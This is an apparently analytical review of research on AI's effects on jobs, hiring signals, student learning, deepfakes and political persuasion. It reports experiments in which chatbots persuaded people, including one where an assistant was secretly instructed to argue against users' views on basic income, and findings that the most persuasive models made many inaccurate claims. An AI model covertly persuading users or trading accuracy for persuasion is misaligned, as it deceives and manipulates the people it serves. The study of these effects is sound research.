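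The firm wouldn't necessarily make 12% more offers if AI did every interview. If the number of vacancies is fixed, an offer to someone interviewed by AI may replace an offer to someone interviewed by a human. Call centres with high turnover may have enough vacancies to hire every suitable applicant, in which case total offers would rise. Random assignment shows that an AI interview helps the applicant who gets it, but it doesn't show how many vacancies there are.

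### Whether agents favour experienced workers

In Ide and Talamàs's model, AI that only advises helps the least knowledgeable workers most, while AI that works alone favours experts. The trials broadly fit these predictions.

| Tool | Average result | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|
| Disease probabilities for radiologists | No gain in accuracy | No identifiable group |
| Suggested replies in software support | 15% more problems solved an hour | Novices and weaker staff |
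| Suggested replies at Alibaba | Faster chats, better ratings, as many repeat contacts | Weaker staff; the best did worse |
| Suggested code at three companies | 26% more output | Juniors |
| Cursor's coding agent | 39% more accepted changes | Experienced developers accepted more of its code |

The last two rows are the most useful comparison because both concern programmers. Code suggestions helped junior developers more. With the agent, developers whose experience was one standard deviation above average (more than that of roughly five in six colleagues) accepted its code at a 6% higher rate than those with average experience. LeadDev reports that experienced developers were also more likely to ask the agent to plan or explain. In a qualitative study, Feng and Yun (2026) similarly found that experienced engineers kept control by giving agents detailed instructions, while novices either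 relied on agents too much or avoided them. Handing over a whole task requires describing it well and recognising a bad result, and both take experience.

But developers who accept more of an agent's code do not necessarily get more done. Senior developers may ask for things the agent does well, and junior developers may be right to reject the code they do. METR's first trial also counts against a simple rule that agents help experts, since very experienced developers slowed down when given a tool with an agent. None of these studies randomly assigned both novices and experts to do the same work with an assistant, an agent or neither, which would settle the question.

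Predictive AI can also help novices. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a predictive tool that showed taxi drivers where to find passengers. It cut their time without a passenger by 5%, and the least experienced drivers gained most. Both the taxi tool and the support assistant gave beginners knowledge that experienced people already had. The radiologists, by contrast, had to weigh the model's evidence against their own, and neither skill nor experience predicted who would do that well.

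### Hiring, people without jobs and lasting skills

The call-centre study included only people with jobs, so it could not show whether the company later hired more people or fewer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that the company could have answered the same questions with 12% fewer working hours. It might therefore have cut staff, or it might have needed more people if quicker help led customers to ask more questions. It might also have preferred to hire novices, now that they learned faster, or stopped recruiting them once a later tool could answer customers alone. Tests of agents working without supervision, unlike trials of an assistant, provide evidence about that last possibility.

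A normal workplace trial leaves out people who never got a job. Suppose a firm gives half its juniors an AI assistant, finds that they do 30% more work, and then halves its next intake. The trial will show a benefit to juniors but won't count the people the firm turned away. The AI interviewer experiment does include applicants, but the results above cover only the first month after hiring for those who got the job.

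Trials provide the least evidence about how years of AI use affect skills. Outages in the call-centre study suggest that staff learned from the assistant over several months. Agents may have a different effect. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), people built a website either with an agent writing the code or mostly by themselves, then answered questions about the code and tried to extend it. Those who used the agent were more productive but understood what they had built less well. A plausible explanation is that support workers had to read each suggestion before sending it, whereas people can accept a working website without reading its code.

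Experts may also change over time in ways a short trial misses. The best support staff followed more suggestions each month, although their service got slightly worse. The tool learned from their chats, so if they stop working out new answers, novices will get less help from later versions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues saw no such decline, but their records cover too short a period to rule it out. A long enough trial would need a group that worked without AI for years, and METR already struggles to find programmers who will do without it for half their tasks.

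## Experiments on readers, students and employers: what generated content does to the public

Workplace trials measure what employees produce with a chatbot, but not how it affects the people who receive it. The harms of predictive AI fall mostly on the people it scores, while generated content can affect anyone who comes across it, even if no institution makes a decision about them. Researchers have therefore run experiments on readers and students, and looked at what employers did once applications became easy to write.

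Much of the worry comes from AI writing claims faster than people can check them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI models and champion debaters argued with members of the public by text. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the models wrote 294 words in under a second. The models made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation that lasted about 14 minutes. A reader who spent two minutes on each claim would need over an hour to check them all.

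Software can check facts too. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims. In a sample, its ratings mostly agreed with those of professional fact-checkers. But readers have to suspect a claim before they ask for a check. In the 2026 debates, people's sense that the other side had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate.

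Professionals anticipated some of these effects. In July 2023, Woodruff, Shelby and colleagues held workshops with 54 people in fields such as law, teaching and journalism for *How Knowledge Workers Think Generative AI Will (Not) Transform Their Industries* (2024). Most expected generative AI to do menial work under human review, but they also thought it could worsen disinformation and the loss of skills.

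### Chatbots that argue about politics

Between December 2024 and May 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest experiments on persuasion. The participants were 76,977 British adults, most of whom chatted with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, in which the model argued for a fixed position. On average, their opinions moved 9.4 points further towards that position than those of people who had no such conversation. A chat with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written.

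Giving the models personal information added less than half a point to their persuasive effect, although many people had feared that AI would persuade by tailoring arguments to each person. Telling the models to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling them to be as persuasive as possible.

The most persuasive models were also less accurate. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points. In those chats, the AI made an average of 22.1 checkable claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. Across the whole study, it averaged 5.6 claims per chat, of which 16% were inaccurate. The most persuasive chats therefore contained six or seven inaccurate claims each, compared with about one in an average chat.

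That doesn't mean falsehoods persuade better. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A plausible explanation is that a model told to keep producing facts runs out of good ones.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested models that argued for real candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections. The chats changed people's preferences more than video adverts typically do. In all three countries, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so they may have reacted differently from voters who met the same arguments by chance.

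Newer models gave similar results in 2026. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested seven of them in two survey experiments and found that they were more persuasive than standard campaign adverts. In the debates that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues organised, the human side included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. These debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more. The debaters then practised against the AI but were still less persuasive. They matched it only when the researchers made it write as slowly and as briefly as a person, which suggests that its advantage came from how much information it could supply.

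Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. Among those who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A chat in the week before an election could therefore matter much more than the same chat several months earlier.

### A chatbot with a hidden opinion

In all these studies the researchers paid people to discuss politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant much like ChatGPT and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some of these voters unknowingly used a version instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from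 the government to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Others used the normal assistant and then had one openly persuasive chat on the subject.

The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open chat moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion would shift the vote by about 1 percentage point, an estimate compatible with no effect, and the open chat would shift it by 21.

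The main obstacle was that basic income seldom came up. The researchers chose the topic because it is relevant to everyday questions about jobs and money, and they added economic news and suggested topics to the home page when conversations offered too few openings to discuss it. Even so, the assistant raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention.

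The shortage of openings doesn't explain the whole gap. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who met the intended argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those it reached was about 0.034/0.51, or 0.07, still a fifth of the open chat's effect. Hidden mentions were also shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation against 212. Timing may account for some of the rest, because the researchers measured the open chat's effect immediately, while many of the hidden arguments were weeks old. Among people who had an opening in the last 24 hours, the effect was 0.10, though this group may differ from the others in more than timing.

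Users were slightly more likely to say the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it. A company whose assistant argued harder would presumably lose more users. But a company could also train a model to persuade instead of just instructing it to, or slant its answers on many subjects at once. Velez and colleagues tested neither, and their participants knew they were in a study.

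### Influence campaigns outside the laboratory

Governments and their contractors can create their own opportunities. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian and an Iranian campaign whose accounts the company had banned.

The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did genuine research without knowing who employed them. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operators also used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread far enough to draw fact-checks and official denials. The denials show that officials noticed the claims, but not how many people believed them.

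The incident that spread furthest barely depended on generated content. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that Russian operators, by their own account, posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine. The events featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whom many Poles revile. A Polish news report on one event led a member of the European Parliament to suggest banning Bandera's admirers from entry. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, in which they sometimes took credit for events they had not caused.

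The Iranian operators used seven invented journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million followers on Facebook. The batches of social media comments they generated attracted few likes, views or replies. Another Russian campaign that OpenAI exposed in 2026, built around a website of copied academic work, seems to have reached fairly small audiences too.

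These cases suggest that getting people to see a message is harder than writing it. Ben Nimmo, who investigates such campaigns for OpenAI, made the same point in 2024, LAist reported. But the evidence is incomplete, because OpenAI can see only the use of its own models and only the operators it catches. A more careful group could run a downloaded model on its own computers and never appear in such a report.

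### Were the fears of mass deception overstated?

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that fears about generative AI's effect on misinformation were overblown. People already had access to far more false content than they cared to read, so producing more would change little. The small group that sought it out didn't need it to be well written. The little-read comments and the 40% who never came across the hidden argument both fit this view.

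Darren Linvill, who studies online propaganda at Clemson University, gave NPR a reason for more concern. He said AI was more than a shortcut for the Iranians, because it produced articles authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He thought such a group would have struggled much more a few years earlier. Better writing solved the problem of distribution in this case, because editors at those outlets put the articles in front of their readers.

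People may also start asking chatbots about politics themselves, which would remove the obstacle that held back the hidden persuasion. So far, few do. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that in the last week of September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections and voting, and about 0.01% were requests for advice on how to vote. They also accept that even an effect as small as the one they found could matter in a close election.

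The sceptics have the better evidence on secret persuasion and on floods of comments. Their case is weaker on the open chats, which changed many minds and seem to stay rare only because people lack interest in politics.

### Better stories that resemble each other

Generative AI can improve individual pieces of writing for readers while reducing the variety of what they have to read. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser tested this in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024). They asked about 300 people to write an eight-sentence story. Some had no help, some could get one idea from GPT-4, and some could get up to five. Other people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered AI help.

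Stories by writers who could get up to five ideas from AI scored about 8% higher for novelty and 9% higher for usefulness, which included suitability for publication, than stories written without AI ideas. The least inventive writers gained the most. But a comparison of the texts showed that the stories written with AI ideas were more alike than those written without. A judge who reads one story at a time can't see this similarity, and neither can the author, who has good reason to use the AI's ideas.

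In the call-centre study, too, the messages of weaker staff came to resemble those of stronger staff. That was an improvement, because customers with the same billing problem want the same correct answer, whereas a magazine editor publishing 20 stories wants them to differ. The story experiment may overstate the similarity, since all the ideas came from one model that had received much the same request, while professional writers can use different models and challenge their suggestions. It may also understate the similarity, because participants wrote for only a few minutes and had to turn the idea into a story themselves.

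### Cover letters that no longer identify good workers

Sameness causes a different problem when readers use writing to tell people apart. A carefully tailored cover letter can show that an applicant is good at the job if good applicants find it easier to write, a kind of signal the economist Michael Spence described in 1973. Suppose a tailored letter adds $5 to what a programmer can expect to earn from an application. A strong programmer understands the job quickly and spends $3 worth of time on the letter, while a weak one would need $12 worth. Only the strong programmer writes it, so the employer can rely on it. If software writes the letter for a few cents, both programmers send one, and it no longer helps the employer tell them apart.

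In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a site where employers hire people for single tasks. They used a language model to score how closely each application fitted the job. Before such models were common, an application that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by $26, when prices ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring also predicted who would complete the work. After the models spread, tailoring no longer predicted this, and employers' willingness to pay for it fell sharply.

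Galdin and Silbert then simulated the same market with no informative letters. The most able fifth of workers got 19% fewer jobs, and the least able fifth got 14% more. Wages fell by 5%, partly because able workers tended to charge more and could no longer show employers their ability. Employers lost almost nothing, since lower wages made up for less able hires.

On the same site, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the launch of an AI letter-writing tool in April 2023. Only people with certain paid memberships could use it, and employers couldn't see who had. In a version revised in November 2026, they report that the link between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer weakened by 52%. It also weakened for letters written without the tool, so people who still wrote their own letters lost their advantage too.

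They found no change in total hiring, completed jobs or wages over the five months after the launch. Different people may have got the jobs, but if employers had hired many more weak workers, fewer jobs would probably have been completed. The simulation may be wrong to assume that employers find no substitute for the letters. Cui and colleagues found one in the site's reputation score, which summarises a worker's past reviews and determines the order in which employers see applications. The link between this score and employers' replies rose by 22%. Generated letters therefore made employers rely more on an automatic ranking, which favours established workers and gives newcomers less chance to win work with a good letter.

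### Students who do better until the tool is gone

Homework can mislead a teacher in the same way, and the student may lose more than the teacher. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), ran a trial with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. In each maths session, the teacher explained a topic, and students practised it and then took a test without help. The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, a tutoring version, or only their books and notes. The tutoring version used hints from teachers and was designed not to give the answer away.

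| Help during practice | Practice score compared with books and notes | Test score compared with books and notes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutoring version | 127% higher | About the same |

Many students asked the ordinary chatbot for the answer, and they didn't think they had learned less. The tutor avoided the harm, but students who used it did much better in practice and no better on the test. Call-centre staff, by contrast, kept some of their speed when their assistant broke down, but they had used it for months. The students took the test straight after practice, so the trial can't show what years of doing homework this way would do.

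Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues on philosophical grounds, without data, that people who can get reliable answers may stop learning for themselves, the same worry as in Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's model. The Turkish trial is an imperfect test of this because the ordinary chatbot solved only about half the problems correctly. Students had a reason to check its work and still learned less. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, so students have less reason to check.

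### Sexual deepfakes and the European ban

A deepfake is an image, video or recording that AI has made or altered to look real. Sexual deepfakes show real people naked or in sexual situations without their consent, and "nudification" apps make them from ordinary photographs. Unlike most of the other harms, this one doesn't depend on what an audience believes or learns. A picture can humiliate the woman in it even if it reaches only people she knows and they all realize it is fake. Researchers can't ethically test this by experiment, so the evidence comes from victims and incidents.

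One such incident led the European Union to ban AI "nudifier" apps. In 2026 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced nude images of people who had not consented, which caused worldwide outrage, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). The EU added the ban to its AI Act in July, in the same amendment that postponed the rules on hiring and credit software. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Michael McNamara, who helped take it through the European Parliament, said the apps' victims were "overwhelmingly women" (European Parliament's *AI Act*).

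Companies may not sell an AI system for making such images, or one without reasonable safety measures to prevent it, as the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) explains. The second rule matters more for general chatbots like Grok, whose makers can say they never intended this use. Regulators and courts will have to decide which measures are reasonable. The AI Act mostly leaves out people who use AI for private purposes, so a pupil who makes a nude picture of a classmate would normally be dealt with under criminal law.

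Another European rule, in force since 2 August 2026, requires labels on deepfakes, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A label may help a voter who sees a fake speech by a politician, but it does very little to help a person depicted in a fake nude.

### Forerunners in recommendation feeds

Some of these harms are older than generative AI, because social media feeds already influenced what people read. These feeds are predictive systems that estimate how likely a user is to read or share each post and put the highest-scoring posts first. For three months around the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the usual Facebook and Instagram feeds of randomly chosen users with posts in chronological order. They reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior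 in an election campaign?* (2023) that these users saw quite different content and spent less time on the sites, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. Critics later objected that Facebook had altered its normal feed during the election to limit false stories, which may have narrowed the difference. Still, as with the chatbot with a hidden opinion, changing what people saw in ordinary use had much less effect than feared.

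The finding about stories also has a close parallel in research on recommendations. In *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (2009), Daniel Fleder and Kartik Hosanagar used a model of online shopping to show that recommendations can lead each customer to a wider range of products while concentrating total sales on fewer of them, because many customers discover the same new products.

It is harder to find a precedent in earlier systems for the damage to cover letters. A predictive model can misjudge an applicant, but it doesn't write competing applications. The closest precedent for sexual deepfakes is photo-editing software, which took time and skill to use. Predictive AI plays a part only after the picture is made, if a feed recommends it to people who know the victim.

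## Payroll and hiring data: jobs before and after each wave

Economists have used payroll records and job advertisements to look for the effect of each wave on jobs. These sources can show that hiring has slowed, whereas a workplace trial leaves out everyone the firm decided not to hire.

In most of these studies, researchers rank occupations or firms by their exposure to AI, pick the date when the technology arrived, and compare how employment then changed in the more and less exposed groups. Suppose the number of bookkeepers goes from 100 to 104 after that date, while the number of plumbers goes from 100 to 110. If both numbers would have grown equally without AI, there are now 6 fewer bookkeepers than there would have been, a shortfall of 5.5%.

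The study of the call centre's staggered rollout used the same reasoning, but everyone there did the same job for the same company. Bookkeepers and plumbers differ in schooling, pay and how much their work depends on new construction, and any of these differences could explain the gap. The comparison also misses any effect that AI has on both groups equally.

The main studies of the three waves differ in what they count and how they measure exposure.

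| Kind of AI | Periods compared | What the researchers counted | How they measured exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive AI | 2010–12 and 2016–18 | Job advertisements at about a million workplaces | Scores for the jobs each workplace advertised |
| Generative AI | Before and after November 2022 | People on company payrolls | Scores for occupations |
| AI agents | Before and after September 2025 | Job advertisements by 1,784 listed companies | Movements in each company's share price |

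### Predictive AI and job advertisements up to 2018

*Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2022) uses job advertisements that the data company Burning Glass gathered from about 40,000 company websites and job boards. It treats a firm's advertisements in each local labour market as a separate workplace. It leaves out information and business-service firms, many of which sell AI, to focus on firms that use it.

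Because they had no record of which workplaces used AI, they calculated each workplace's exposure from the jobs it advertised in 2010–12, using the scores by Felten and colleagues, by Webb, and by Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock. They then counted advertisements that asked for skills such as machine learning or image recognition, since a firm that adopts AI often needs someone to run it. These advertisements rose sharply after 2015. A workplace one standard deviation more exposed than another on the Felten score (roughly the difference between finance and mining) increased its AI advertisements by about 16% more. The figure was almost the same when they compared only workplaces within the same firm.

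The more exposed workplaces also advertised fewer other jobs, and fewer jobs overall. Most of that decline came between 2014 and 2018, when AI hiring was rising fastest. These workplaces also stopped asking for some skills and started asking for new ones, which suggests that the remaining jobs changed too.

The fall in hiring appeared in every test with the Felten score and in most tests with Webb's, but not with the machine-learning score. Acemoglu and colleagues had expected this difference because the machine-learning score rates what AI might soon do, not what it could already do. That explanation is reasonable, but the result still depends on which score one trusts.

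Their theory shows when hiring should fall. If AI takes over a small share s of a workplace's tasks, employment in its other jobs changes by

s × [(e × r − 1) × c − 1]

Here c is the proportion by which AI cuts the cost of those tasks, r is the share of the saving that the firm passes on in lower prices, and e is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. The final −1 represents the work people lose, and the rest represents the hiring that extra sales bring.

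For example, an insurer might use AI to do 10% of its tasks at 20% lower cost and pass on the whole saving to customers, who buy 3% more for every 1% off the price. Employment in its other jobs changes by 0.1 × (2 × 0.2 − 1), a fall of 6%. AI would have to halve the cost of those tasks for the insurer to need as many people as before. The fall in job advertisements therefore suggests that early AI replaced some work without saving firms much.

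Acemoglu and colleagues found no relation between exposure to AI and employment across whole industries and occupations. Pay did not fall in more exposed occupations either. They concluded that AI was still too small, relative to the American labour market, to have a visible effect. Clerks whom one insurer no longer needed may also have gone to work for another, which would leave the total number of clerks unchanged.

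By contrast, Babina and co-authors, whom Acemoglu and colleagues cite, found that firms that visibly invested in AI grew faster than others. But those firms also had more cash and higher profit margins, so they might have grown faster anyway. Measuring a workplace's exposure to AI by the jobs it advertised years earlier reduces this problem, though it counts many workplaces that never adopted AI as exposed.

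### Generative AI and young workers

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, a payroll company whose clients together employ more than 26 million American workers. Their main sample consists of 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees at firms that appear in the data every month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by Eloundou and colleagues' exposure score and compared employment before and after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

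The researchers found no economy-wide loss of jobs. By June 2026, total employment in the sample had grown by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the same exposed occupations grew by about 10%.

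The gap came mainly from reduced hiring. Since 2022, both hiring and departures at American firms have fallen as a share of staff. The rate at which young workers left their jobs dropped no less in highly exposed occupations than in those with little exposure, so dismissals can't explain the difference. Suppose the phone company has 100 young customer-service staff, loses 30 of them a year and hires 30. If only 25 now leave but it hires only 15, it will have 90 a year later without having dismissed any more people than before, so it would have no AI layoffs to announce.

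Basic pay hardly differed between more and less exposed occupations. One explanation, based on Autor and Thompson's theory, is that AI removed expert tasks in some jobs and simple tasks in others, so the effects on pay cancelled out. Employers may also be slow to change salaries. The payroll data leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which make up a large part of pay in some exposed jobs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records of how people use Claude. For each standard deviation increase in how often users handed over whole tasks, employment of 22 to 25 year olds grew by about 10 percentage points less. Where users more often worked on a task together with Claude, there was no such slowdown among the young, and employment of people over 40 grew slightly faster. The records don't show users' jobs, so they link AI use to hiring only indirectly, but the three economists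 consider this their most direct evidence of how AI affects hiring.

### How many jobs the 19% represents

The 19% is a gap between more exposed and less exposed jobs, so a worker who moves from the first to the second widens it twice, by shrinking one group and enlarging the other. In November 2022, 57 of every 100 young workers in the sample were in the two most exposed groups. Suppose five of them had taken less exposed jobs instead, with no change in total employment. The two most exposed groups would have shrunk from 57 to 52 and the others would have grown from 43 to 48, which the same calculation would show as an 18% shortfall.

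The actual figures are similar. Total employment of 22 to 25 year olds fell by only about 2%, because growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the loss. Employment grew in every older age group, so young people as a whole probably fared somewhat worse. But the 19% is not the share of young people whom AI has put out of work.

A Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), is consistent with these findings. Among graduates with the degrees most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%. Part of the fall in earnings came from graduates moving into lower-paying sectors. Employment figures don't capture this loss, because a computing graduate who sells phones still counts as employed.

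The headline figure in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* has also changed. Earlier versions led with relative declines of 13% and then 16%, estimated by comparing workers within the same firm. The revision leads with the simpler calculation, which puts the gap at 15% in July 2025 and 19% in June 2026. The within-firm estimates are still negative for young workers, but their precision varies between samples, and they changed when the team improved its data processing.

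### Education and the national surveys

The most serious weakness that Brynjolfsson and colleagues report concerns education. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% of workers with a degree, so the comparison is partly between graduates and everyone else. In a longer sample of firms, which goes back to 2018, employment of young workers grew by 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates reduces this gap to 9 points. In the main sample, the same adjustment reduces the gap from 19 points to 6, which is compatible with no effect.

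If the pandemic left new graduates less well prepared, employers might have hired fewer of them even without AI. But AI could also reduce hiring of graduates because of their education, since language models are good at the written, standardised knowledge that colleges teach. In that case, adjusting for education removes part of the effect that the researchers want to measure. Among jobs that few graduates do, young people's employment fell in those most exposed to AI and grew in those least exposed, so worse-prepared graduates can't be the whole explanation.

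The payroll sample also shows a larger gap than national data do, and it over-represents large firms and exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the difference in young people's employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the payroll data. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, it was only 2 points, which could be due to chance.

Most of this discrepancy comes from a few sectors. In professional, information and financial services, the two sources nearly agree, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. In education, health and public administration, the payroll data show a gap of 7 points, while the survey shows young people's employment growing 25 points *faster* in the most exposed occupations. The Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey in 2024, which especially affected these sectors, so some of those 25 points may be an artefact.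 Even so, applying the 19% to the whole country would be unwise.

### Interest rates, the pandemic and remote work

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. A Brookings review, *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*, describes work by Iscenko and Curto Millet, who found that advertisements for jobs exposed to AI were already falling faster than those for other jobs in 2022. They argue that the timing fits rising interest rates better than it fits language models. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* reached a similar result.

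Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this using a measure of how strongly each occupation had reacted to earlier changes in interest rates. The 18-point gap did not change when they controlled for that sensitivity. Construction jobs, for example, are sensitive to interest rates but have little exposure to AI, so higher rates should have narrowed the gap. The measure uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may understate the effect of higher rates on software companies. But excluding technology firms and computing jobs made little difference, and the gap kept widening after rates stopped rising and began to fall.

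The pandemic is harder to rule out as an explanation. By mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations had risen about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth since 2018–19. That gain was gone by November 2022. If firms were only undoing the hiring boom, the decline would have stopped there, but it continued for another 17 points. The boom is therefore a poor explanation for most of the later fall. Measuring from the peak, however, would attribute far too much of the decline to AI, because it would include the reversal of the boom.

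A third possibility is remote work. New employees learn partly by sitting near experienced ones, so a firm whose staff work from home may prefer people who already know the job. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles, found that accounting for remote work greatly weakens the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as they could on payroll data and still found the link. The disagreement seems to come from the data, and neither team has resolved it.

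A general hiring freeze would also hurt young workers most, because people without jobs depend on hiring more than people who have them. It could hurt occupations exposed to AI more than others, since many require a degree and people enter them at 22 or later. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, and among workers aged 18 to 21.

Estimates that extend an old trend can't separate these causes. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued. That trend would have produced about 33.4 million jobs, so growth only about 0.65 percentage points a year slower since 2019 would explain the whole shortfall. The researchers who made the estimate acknowledge that interest rates and the end of pandemic hiring may account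 for part of it. More tellingly, white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

I think it is likely that generative AI has reduced junior hiring in some office occupations, though by less than the raw gap.

 

### Studies that found no effect

Several researchers have looked for an effect of generative AI and found none. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard studied the use of AI tools in 2023 and 2024 among 25,000 employees at 7,000 firms. According to Digital Applied (2026), they found no significant effect on wages or hours worked. This is good evidence against a sudden upheaval, because the earnings data come from official registers rather than people's memories. But data on employees' wages and hours provide little information about people who were not hired, and the American gap has kept widening since 2024,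 the last year the study covers.

The Yale Budget Lab, a research centre that publishes regular updates on AI and jobs, looks at the whole American workforce. *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, published by Brookings and written by the team behind the lab's first report, explains the reasoning that if AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the share of workers in highly exposed jobs should fall. In the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release, that share barely moved. The lab also tracks how long people from exposed occupations stay unemployed, Fortune (2026) reports. Its analysis of 14 October 2026 again found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

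The Yale result and the payroll result can both be right. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, and a little over half of them were in the more exposed occupations. A 19% shortfall among those workers equals only about 1% of all employment. If half of all workers were in exposed jobs, losing that 1% would reduce those jobs' share of employment from 50% to about 49.5%, a change that a survey of the whole workforce could easily miss.

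Unemployment figures for young people are less consistent. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) finds that unemployment since late 2022 has risen more in exposed occupations, especially among the young. People in those occupations are taking longer to find new jobs but are not losing jobs faster, which agrees with the payroll evidence on hiring. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no unusual rise in graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even after counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. It did find some sign of higher unemployment where remote work is common.

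These two results cover different people. The unemployed people in Kaymak's study have already had a job in an exposed occupation, while many of Fairlie and Wu's graduates are looking for their first. Graduates may also have settled for other work, which would affect the earnings figures in *Graduating into Disruption* but not count as unemployment.

### From agent use to job advertisements

Borri and colleagues had no list they trusted of occupations exposed to agents and no record of which companies used agents, so they inferred exposure from share prices in three steps.

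The weekly growth rate of agentic tokens in OpenRouter's traffic (those in responses that end with a tool call) varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 36%.

Next, they compared each company's share price with that growth over 26 weeks, using the equation

company's return = a + b × growth in agent use + m × market return + unexplained part

The number b is the company's exposure to agents. Including the market's return removes the part of a share's movement that follows the whole stock market. If a retailer's shares tend to rise by 0.5% and a hospital chain's tend to fall by 0.5% in weeks when agent use grows unusually fast and the market is flat, the retailer has the higher exposure. A high b therefore marks companies whose shareholders gain when agents spread, perhaps because investors expect lower wage bills, rather than companies whose business is threatened by agents.

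Finally, they checked whether companies with a higher b went on to advertise fewer jobs. The advertisements came from Lightcast, which supplied Acemoglu and colleagues under an earlier name. They matched 34.8 million of them to listed companies and compared each company's average monthly number of advertisements over the following months with its average over the previous three months, allowing for its industry, size, profits and recent share performance.

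The table shows how much advertising growth differed for a company one standard deviation more exposed than average. The measure of general AI use combines all tokens, spending and user numbers on OpenRouter.

| Exposure measured | Over six months | Over nine months |
|---|---|---|
| Agent use alone | −2.11% | −3.20% |
| General AI use alone | −0.41% (could be chance) | −2.14% |
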